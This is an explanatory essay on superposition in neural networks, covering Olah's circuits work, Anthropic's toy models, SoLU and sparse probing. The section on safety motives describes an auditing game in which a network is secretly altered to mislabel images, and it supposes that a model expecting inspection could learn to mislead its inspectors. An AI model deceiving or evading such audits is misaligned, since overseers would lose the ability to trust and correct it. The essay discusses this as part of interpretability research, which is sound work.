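# Superposition as the central obstacle to interpretability: the argument of 2022–2023 and how it fared

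## What interpretability researchers had promised before superposition took centre stage

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained neural network computes, from its internal parts upward. A neural network is a large set of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of that procedure, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, and gives AI safety as a strong motive.

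In 2022 and 2023 leading interpretability researchers, above all at the AI company Anthropic, argued that their main difficulty had a single cause. They held that networks represent more properties of their input than they have neurons, so many properties have to share the same neurons. They called this superposition and thought that a mathematical method, dictionary learning, might undo it. Much of the hope that interpretability could help make advanced AI safe came to depend on this argument, but that hope had formed earlier, when the field mostly studied images.

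### Neurons, features and circuits

In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic, compared neural networks to ordinary software. A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary file that a machine can run but a person can hardly read. Training a neural network produces something like the binary directly, without any source code. Interpretability researchers try to recover something that can serve as the source code.

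A network's neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and (in the simplest common design) outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations form a vector, so a layer of 500 neurons gives a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Olah compares the weights to a program's binary, the activations to the program's state while it runs, and features to its variables. Features are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a curve here".

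Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave the founding examples in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One family of neurons in an early layer responds to curves. Each neuron fires for a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations.

The team had seven lines of evidence for this reading. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the images contained curves. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected orientation. Artificial drawings of curves also excited it, while straight lines and sharp corners did so only weakly. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next member of the family began. The other three lines of evidence came from the weights.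 The incoming weights implement a method for detecting curves, the later neurons that use the output detect things like circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. The researchers acknowledged that some rare other stimulus might also excite the neuron, which hardly matters for a curve detector but matters more to someone who wants to know what a model will do in unusual circumstances.

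A circuit is a group of features together with the weights between them. The curve detectors get most of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from a crude detector to a later one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with one weight for each relative position, and the positive weights trace the curve. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights and so suppress the later neuron. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve. A longer circuit, spread over four layers, detects dogs' heads. One set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, and neurons in later layers respond to heads facing either way. The order in these weights surprised Olah and colleagues, who had expected something messy.

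### The claims of 2020 and the neurons that did not fit

From such cases they drew three general claims, which they called "deliberately speculative".

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The authors called this universality.

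A direction here is a weighted combination of neurons. If *a* is the vector of activations and *d* the direction, the strength of the feature is *d*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*a*₂ + … over all the neurons in the layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one of the *d*'s is 1 and the rest are 0. Circuits can be described in the same terms. If *W* is the table of weights between two layers, the connection between a feature with direction *d* in one layer and a feature with direction *e* in the other is *dWe*ᵀ. A researcher can therefore read a connection only after finding the directions at both ends. When neurons and features coincide, this takes no extra work, because the directions are the neurons themselves.

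The support for the claims was uneven. It was strong for a handful of features in one vision model, but Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotes for universality. They had found curve detectors and one other simple family of features in several vision networks of different design. In a later podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said with far more confidence that the same features and circuits form even across different data sets and architectures. In the 2020 essay, he and his colleagues also compared their claims to those of Theodor Schwann, an early cell theorist, who in 1839 made two correct claims about cells and a third that was badly wrong. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's third claim did.

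The team was open about the neurons that did not fit. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The team thought these had no subtle property in common, because the images they generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. They called such neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to one thing monosemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a later essay on the history of the idea, names two other groups, one writing in 2016 and one in 2020, that reported vision neurons firing on unrelated concepts. It also names a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found single neurons no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. That result, if it held generally, would have undercut the whole practice of looking at neurons one by one.

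Polysemantic neurons make circuits especially hard to study. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between meanings, which can't be considered separately. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge and hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

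"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) already contained the explanation that later became central. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The paper called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. It also mentioned the underlying geometry in passing: a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. In 2020, however, superposition was just one of three recurring patterns the paper listed, and nobody was yet presenting it as the central obstacle to interpretability.

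### What this was supposed to do for safety

The fullest early statement of those goals was *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), in which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported what Olah had told him about how interpretability might make artificial general intelligence safer. Hubinger stressed that the account was his own interpretation, but Olah commented under the post that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

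Auditing was at the top of Olah's list. Before releasing a model, its developers would use every available tool to check what it had learned. If they found, for example, that it had learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they would discard it and try again. Hubinger called this a "mulligan", the golf term for a free second shot. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague has to identify the change by examining only the network's internals, not its mistakes. Hubinger said auditing works as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

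The other benefits on the list were that engineers could design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, trainers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, and people might use networks as "microscopes", studying what a network had learned and acting on that knowledge themselves. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act on their own.

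These promises rested on a belief that networks could be understood very thoroughly. Olah pictured a reverse compilation that would turn a network into code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, but faithful to the network and readable by people. Gabriel Goh, a member of the OpenAI team, wrote under the same post that an interpretable version should be able to replace the original network with no effect on its accuracy, and that the team had no interest in readable approximations. This is a very high standard, but the strongest of the safety hopes depends on something like it, because to say that a model is safe, one has to know that nothing in its unexamined parts would make it unsafe.

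In Hubinger's telling, Olah thought interpretability could work for very capable models because weak networks are hard to read for a reason that stronger ones may not share: they lack the capacity for proper concepts and use confused ones instead. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker vision network. Olah expected concepts to grow crisper up to roughly human ability, and after that to become crisp but alien. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, thought the evidence from image classifiers was weak and did not expect manual inspection of weights and neurons to scale. He also argued, in a point that looks stronger now, that a system may use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from it. People understand each other's concepts, for example, yet neuroscientists struggle to find them in the brain's wiring.

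In early 2022, Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collected 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability papers but gave the list as his personal view. One argument was that developers could audit a system and release it only if they were confident it was safe. Others included auditing for deception in particular and the hope that companies and regulators would come to expect such audits before release. A small discussion group rated general help to alignment research first, detecting deception second and the full audit third. Nanda warned against taking the scores seriously and noted that, of the highly rated ideas, the full audit divided people most.

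Nanda called detecting deception "a much lower bar" than a full audit, since one might manage it by looking at random bits of a model and identifying what they do. He offered it as the plan in case interpretability proved harder than he hoped. Finding a circuit for deception is informative even if little of the rest of the model makes sense, but an auditor who finds none can vouch for the model only if the search was complete. Deception was also the case that Hubinger had set aside in 2019. Nanda was optimistic because training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally, so a deceiver with flawless outputs might still be easy to catch from inside. Others in the group replied that a model that expected inspection might learn to mislead without any deceptive thought at the moment of acting. They preferred to use the tools during training, to keep deceivers from forming,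 but Nanda doubted that the tools would keep working under the pressure of training.

### From pictures to text

By then the field had turned to language models. Elhage, Nanda, Olah and colleagues (2021) opened the new programme at Anthropic with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They hoped that reverse engineering would help them explain the safety problems of current models, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. A transformer, the design behind modern language models, alternates attention layers, which move information from one word to another, with MLP layers, which contain the neurons. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers with at most two, all of them attention layers. They left out the MLP layers partly because they had "much less success" with them, and they called this omission a major weakness of the work.

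Leaving out MLP layers let them avoid the problem of what neurons mean. In an attention-only network, they could multiply the weights together into an equivalent form without the intermediate activations. This does not work for MLP layers, because their neurons are non-linear. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained that understanding a transformer with MLP layers requires finding out what the activations in those layers encode.

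Neurons in language models were much harder to interpret than those in vision models. In a blinded test on ordinary transformers, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for what a neuron responded to in only 35 per cent of cases. This figure is rough, since a quick hypothesis can be wrong and a puzzling neuron may only need more thought. Still, the researchers judged polysemantic neurons "especially severe" in language models and considered the failure to understand MLP layers a major obstacle. They tried one of the two solutions proposed in 2020, changing the neurons' activation function to discourage features from sharing neurons. The share of readable neurons rose to 60 per cent, though it was lower in the largest models, and there were signs that the change had merely hidden other features.

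Olah later offered two reasons for the difference. The first is that the features of early vision are common, because almost any photograph has many vertical edges, while a language model may have a feature for one person whose name comes up perhaps once in a hundred million words. Features that rare hardly ever occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference. The second is that a language model can use a far wider range of concepts than an image classifier. The clean neurons he did see in language models tended to stand for very common things, such as the phrase "would not".

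Interpretable neurons were rare in language models, but they did exist. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences, but they also reported a "tremendous amount of interpretable structure" in neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the units of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had since developed to replace neurons. The pessimism of 2022 about language-model neurons may have gone too far, but researchers acted on it at the time.

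It was also hard to reconcile with the expectation that better models would be easier to read. That expectation could still hold if the concepts in a language model are crisp but lie along directions that don't match any single neuron. The 2020 claims allow for this, because they defined features as directions from the start. But then the wiring diagram no longer shows where the features are, and researchers have to find them before they can trace the circuits or carry out the audit.

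Superposition then moved from a list of patterns to the centre of the field. In his February 2023 talk, Olah said the value of the work for safety would "rise or fall" on this question. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), published that May, he made the most ambitious safety goal depend on solving superposition and scaling the methods to large models. Did naming superposition as the obstacle reduce what interpretability researchers promised to achieve even if they solved it, or only change when they expected to deliver it?

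## How a network can store more features than it has neurons

In 2020, superposition was a guess about why InceptionV1 had a clean car detector in one layer but spread the car feature across dog neurons in the next. Nobody could check the guess directly, because nobody had a list of the network's features to compare with its neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training networks small enough to analyse closely on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They then looked at where each feature ended up in the network.

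The superposition hypothesis starts from a fact that the 2020 essay had mentioned in passing. A layer has far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons. Such directions overlap slightly. If two directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1, then a feature with strength 1 along one of them produces a reading of 0.1 along the other, even when the other feature is absent. This false signal, called interference, does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. A network that stores its features along such directions works like a noisy copy of a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

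### The toy model

The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. *S* is the sparsity, and *p* = 1 − *S* is the probability that a feature is active. The network has to compress the list into a smaller number *m* of hidden values and then rebuild it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

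ReLU, the activation function of the simplest neurons, turns negative numbers into zero. *W* is a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns, and its column *W*ᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i*. The hidden vector *h* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To estimate feature *i*, the network takes the dot product of *h* with *W*ᵢ, adds a constant *b*ᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. Because the network uses *W* both to compute *h* and to estimate the features, it is clear which direction belongs to which feature.

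Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the average of

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. A detector for floppy ears matters a lot to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, and many other features hardly matter to it at all. The set-up thus assumes that features are rare, that there are more of them than neurons, and that some are worth more than others. Elhage and colleagues thought all this plausible for real data.

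"Toy Models of Superposition" began with a small network that had five features to represent in two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A second network, identical but without the ReLU, kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse they were. Experiments with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results, and the least important features were the first to go into superposition.

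### Why one ReLU makes the difference

For a network without the ReLU, which is called linear, earlier work by Saxe and colleagues leads to a simple approximate formula for the loss:

*L* ~ Σ *I*ᵢ (1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is what Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. It shrinks as each feature's direction approaches length one, which is how the network gains from storing it. The second sum is interference. It contains squares, so a false reading of −0.5 costs exactly as much as one of +0.5, and a linear network has no means of removing either.

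Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short argument that a network without a non-linear step can't gain from accepting many small overlaps between features. They use a nearly identical model with equally important features. Without the non-linear step, storing features reduces the error by an amount proportional to Σ(2λ − λ²), where the λ's are the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*, the table of all dot products between feature directions. Each term is at most 1, and at most *m* eigenvalues are nonzero because everything has to pass through *m* dimensions. The reduction therefore can't exceed that from storing *m* features perfectly. Spreading more features over the same dimensions can at best match this, and once features differ in importance, keeping the top *m* is better.

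The ReLU changes the second sum. When features are rare, most of the loss from interference would come from inputs with a single active feature. If that feature has strength 1, the loss is

*L*₁ = Σ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

The ReLU now acts on the interference. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative, the ReLU turns the false reading into zero, and the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. It also lowers the true reading a little, so the weights have to grow to compensate. Errors remain when two or more features are active together, which seldom happens if the features are rare.

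Two equally important features and one hidden dimension are enough to show the trade-off. The arithmetic below is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. Each feature is active with probability *p* and, when active, takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

One option is to store the first feature and drop the second, with *W* = [1, 0]. The network then reconstructs the first feature perfectly. For the second, it can only output a constant, and the constant that minimizes the expected squared error is the feature's average value, *p*/2. The error is then the feature's variance. Since the feature's average square is *p*/3, this variance is *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

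The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, with *W* = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden value is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the output for the larger is the difference between them and the output for the smaller is zero, so each output is wrong by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability *p*², so the expected total squared error is *p*²/3.

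Storing both is cheaper when *p*²/3 is less than *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which means when *p* is below 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of dropping one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.2133 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

At *p* = 0.05, dropping a feature adds about 19 times as much loss as storing it in superposition. This ratio grows as features get rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature falls with *p* and the loss from superposition falls with *p*². Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive the same comparison for networks of any size. If each dimension of a network stores one feature, storing another in the opposite direction to one of them always reduces the loss, as long as the features are independent and rare enough.

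The effect doesn't depend on the ReLU in particular. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced it with odd powers, such as the cube, and proved that with enough very rare features, a network with *d* hidden dimensions and a cubic activation can reduce error by on the order of *d*² times as much as any arrangement without overlaps.

### A sharp change and a gradual one

The two loss curves in the example are smooth, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where they cross. Elhage and colleagues found such abrupt changes in trained networks. They again used two features and one dimension, and varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They also varied how often the features were active, from always to one time in a hundred, and trained ten networks for each combination. The results formed a map with three regions. In one, the networks stored only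 the first feature, and in another, only the second. In the third, where the features were rare, the networks stored both in opposite directions.

The borders between these regions were mostly sharp. Elhage and colleagues then calculated the exact loss of the three arrangements, and a map of which one had the lowest loss looked much like the map from training. They called the sharp transitions phase changes, by analogy with ice and water.

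The paper was published with comments from outside researchers who had repeated parts of it. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature loss exactly, without the bias, and found an arrangement missing from the paper. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 0.71, so the network stores only the sum of the features and the two can't be distinguished. (With a bias allowed, this gives exactly the same loss as dropping one feature in the example above, so the threshold stays at 4/7.) He also found that the best weights shift gradually across some borders, which explains a blurry patch in the experimental map. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the map looks quite different with other activation functions. The trade-off between benefit and interference therefore seems robust, but the position of the borders is specific to this set-up.

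The transition also looks more gradual when there are many features. Guo and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, some features had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically alike. As the network widened, the number of features it represented grew continuously until it represented all of them. At every width they tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

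### Fractions of a dimension

If features share dimensions, it makes sense to ask how much of a dimension each one gets. Elhage and colleagues came to this question through an oddity. They trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They expected the average number of dimensions per stored feature to fall smoothly as features became rarer, but it lingered at 1 and again at 1/2. To see what individual features were doing, they defined the dimensionality of feature *i* as

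*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* scaled to length one. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including *i* itself, shows up along that direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and one that the network has dropped has a dimensionality of 0. For two features in opposite directions, the feature contributes 1 to the denominator and its partner contributes (−1)² = 1, so each has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. An opposite pair fits two features into one dimension, as in the worked example, and training settled on such pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

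Three features at the corners of a triangle have a dimensionality of 2/3 each, four at the corners of a tetrahedron have 3/4, and five in a pentagon have 2/5. In the trained networks, the dimensionalities of individual features clustered at values like these. The features formed small groups of this kind, each at right angles to the rest, so only features in the same group could interfere with one another.

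Incomplete training can look like superposition in measurements like this. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 hidden dimensions and, in one case, only 20 features, so each feature could have had its own dimension. At 99 per cent sparsity, about 82 per cent of the features still seemed to be in superposition. The networks had not trained for long enough, because very rare features provide few examples to learn from.

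Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and partly a quirk of their model. The geometry depended on treating all features alike. When they made one of the five features in a pentagon gradually rarer, the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs. Correlations between features also changed the geometry. Features that always occur together ended up at right angles where possible and side by side otherwise, while features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions.

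### From directions to neurons

The model so far contains no polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer contains no neurons in the relevant sense. Rotating all the directions in *W* together would preserve their lengths and the angles between them, so *W*ᵀ*W* and the network's outputs would stay exactly the same. But each hidden value would be a different mixture of features. The axes of such a layer are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to ask whether one of them stands for a single feature.

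An activation function on the hidden layer changes this, because it acts on each hidden value separately, so a rotation would alter the result. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A transformer's MLP layers have a privileged basis, but its residual stream, the vector that carries information from one layer to the next, doesn't.

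A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to. The researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer, *h* = ReLU(*Wx*), and trained networks with ten features of declining importance and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the network dropped the other five. When they were active between about 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, while the next three shared the remaining two. By 8 per cent, no neuron represented only one feature. Below about 4 per cent, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

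The same training process can therefore produce both kinds of neuron, even in one layer. An important or common feature gets a neuron of its own because interference with it would add a lot to the loss. Rarer and less important features have to share. This fits the old observation that some neurons in a layer make sense and others don't, though the tidy patterns here are best cases, because the researchers trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. They also pointed out a flaw in the design. The network only has to copy its input, so the ReLU in the hidden layer just gets in the way, and where possible, training pushes the neurons into the range where the ReLU does nothing.

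### Computing while in superposition

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition. If it could only store them in compressed form, it might unpack them before using them, and interpretability researchers could hope to find them cleanly separated where the computation happened. They gave the network a task that needs the hidden ReLU. The inputs now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. One way to do this uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With three features and six neurons, training found exactly this solution.

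They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features two neurons each. When the features were common, each neuron served one feature. When they were active 10 per cent of the time, a few neurons served several, and at 0.1 per cent all of them were highly polysemantic. The networks still computed useful approximations of the absolute values. At the levels in between, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve only one feature each. Many others had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights, so a neuron would appear to have a single meaning if judged by its strongest activations. Neurons in language models often behave like this.

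The researchers could work out most of the mechanism in one of the networks. Some neurons weighted two features unequally. Such a neuron might multiply the first feature by 2 and the second by −½, then multiply its result by ½ for the first output and by 2 for the second. Each feature comes out at the right size, because 2 × ½ = 1 in both cases. But when the first feature has strength 1, it also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the second output, while the second feature adds at most ½ × ½ = ¼ to the first. Whenever the first feature would cause this large error, a separate neuron pushes the second output far below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

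How much computation this amounts to is debatable. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) counts the 2022 paper among models that involve "almost no computation". Computing absolute values is indeed a modest test, since the network handles each feature separately and doesn't have to combine features the way a circuit would. The 2024 paper instead describes a network that takes in many yes-or-no features in superposition and computes, for pairs of them, whether both are present. It does this in one layer, with far fewer neurons than the number of pairs it checks. This network is a theoretical construction, so it shows that richer computation in superposition is possible, but not that training would find it.

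### How many features fit

A layer has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions in which to store features, but the number it can use is limited by how many features are active at the same time. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, doubling the number of features doubles the number active on a typical input, and their interference adds up.

Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements, makes this precise. To recover a list of *n* numbers of which at most *k* are non-zero, one needs at least on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) measurements. Elhage and colleagues applied this to their model by treating the *m* hidden values as measurements. Compressed-sensing methods may use any calculation they like to recover the signal, while the toy model has only one table of weights and a ReLU. If the best methods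 need that many measurements, so does the toy model. (The proof assumes that the network recovers every sparse input closely and that *W* roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.)

In the toy model about *pn* features are active at a time, so *k* is about *pn* and *n*/*k* is about 1/*p*. The requirement becomes

*m* ≥ *C* · *n* · *p* log(1/*p*)

for some constant *C*. With *p* fixed, everything on the right except *n* is constant, and the largest possible number of features is proportional to *m*. Doubling the dimensions doubles the limit. How many features there can be per dimension depends on the sparsity. Leaving *C* aside, 1/(*p* log(1/*p*)) is about 4 when features are active 10 per cent of the time, 22 at 1 per cent and 145 at 0.1 per cent.

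Guo and colleagues reached the same expression from the opposite direction, by asking how wide a network must be before training leads it to represent every feature. The required width grows like *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of active features. How fast this width grows with *n* depends heavily on whether *p* is held fixed. If extra features are so rare that *E* stays the same, the width grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the number of features can again be exponential in the number of dimensions. Nobody knows whether fixed *p* or fixed *E* is closer to the truth for a large language model, whose additional features may well be rarer than the ones it already has.

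A layer could represent exponentially many features, but a network can compute far fewer. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, a network with *m* neurons can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* features. That is still far more features than neurons.

### What might carry over to real networks

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the geometry. Their main reason for confidence was that the toy models reproduced what people had seen in real neurons, which is fairly weak support because they had built the models to explain those neurons. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025)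 has since reported that four families of open language models match a prediction from a toy model of this kind.

Superposition in the toy model depends on how often each feature occurs and how much it matters, and the researchers had no way to measure either in a real network. They therefore couldn't say whether superposition would become more or less common as networks grew. They didn't know whether the absolute value function was typical of what networks compute, or how much correlations between real features would change the results. They also couldn't use the loss to measure how much superposition helps a network compute, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

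Elhage and colleagues also built the toy model on the assumption that there are features to find. Its data consist of separate, independent properties, and its first step turns each one into a direction. For real networks, they had no definition of a feature that fully satisfied them. Their working definition was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular.

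## What superposition was said to explain about earlier failures

The toy models showed that superposition can happen in a neural network, but in 2022 there was little direct evidence on whether it had caused the trouble researchers were having with real networks. *Softmax Linear Units*, which came out about three months before the toy models, acknowledged this. It said interpretability researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation simply because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives. The explanation was also convenient, because one cause seemed to account for several separate disappointments, most of them with language models.

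### Neurons that fit no single description

The most obvious failure was that researchers couldn't make sense of most neurons in language models. On the superposition account, such a neuron responds to an odd mix of things because several features share it. Those features have no common theme, so studying the neuron more closely won't reveal one. Rotating the layer's axes to find better "neurons" won't help either, because the layer has only one axis per dimension and more features than dimensions.

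The account also implies that polysemantic neurons are useful to the network. If sharing neurons lets a network represent more features, then a network that can't share them should perform worse. Elhage and colleagues were able to check this with their activation function for discouraging sharing, the softmax linear unit or SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share makes strong neurons suppress weak ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out nearly unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with a neuron to itself therefore keeps its strength, and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

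Models with SoLU performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, although a new activation function can also hurt a network for reasons unrelated to superposition. The team then added a layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed size, right after the SoLU. The new models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size up to 50 billion parameters, with a difference equivalent to changing the model's size by about 5 per cent or less.

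To test whether the neurons had become more readable, members of the team judged 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent held for models with 1 to 40 layers. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU showed roughly half the gain, so the new activation function did not account for all of it.

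When SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its activity is spread over many neurons, the normalization enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that features in superposition were getting through this way, which would explain part of the recovered performance. SoLU had made some features easier to read, but it may have made others harder to find. The team called the results "moderate evidence" for superposition.

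*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee and colleagues, provided more direct evidence using sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a network's activations whether the input contains some feature, and a sparse probe uses at most *k* neurons. If it works well with *k* = 1, a single neuron carries the feature, but if it needs several neurons, superposition is one possible reason.

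Gurnee and colleagues' best case was compound words. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it receives "social security" as two tokens and must combine them to represent the phrase's meaning. The researchers probed for 21 such compounds and found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a compound from text containing only one of its words. In a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. But when the researchers added up the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security", the sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The three neurons' many other triggers are mostly different, so only "social security" activates all three strongly. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among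 neurons in a real language model.

Word sequences are well suited to superposition. There are far more common sequences than neurons, and only one two-word sequence can end at any point in a text, so these features never interfere by being active together. The team also worked out that neurons in superposition should combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, which filter out weak signals. They measured this in all seven of their models, and the first quarter of the layers stood out sharply.

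In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to only one kind of text, such as French, code in the programming language Go or patent documents. When the researchers fixed the French neuron at zero, the smallest model's loss on French text rose by 8 per cent, while its loss on other text hardly changed. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2 per cent. The toy models had suggested this sort of division. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't prove that the French neuron was monosemantic, though, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in their samples.

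A probe that needs several neurons isn't always evidence of superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three clean neurons, one each for living people, women and soccer players. No single neuron would identify such players, but the three together would. This objection applies less to the compound words, because the researchers had seen individual neurons fire on unrelated sequences in that case.

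### Neurons that look cleaner than they are

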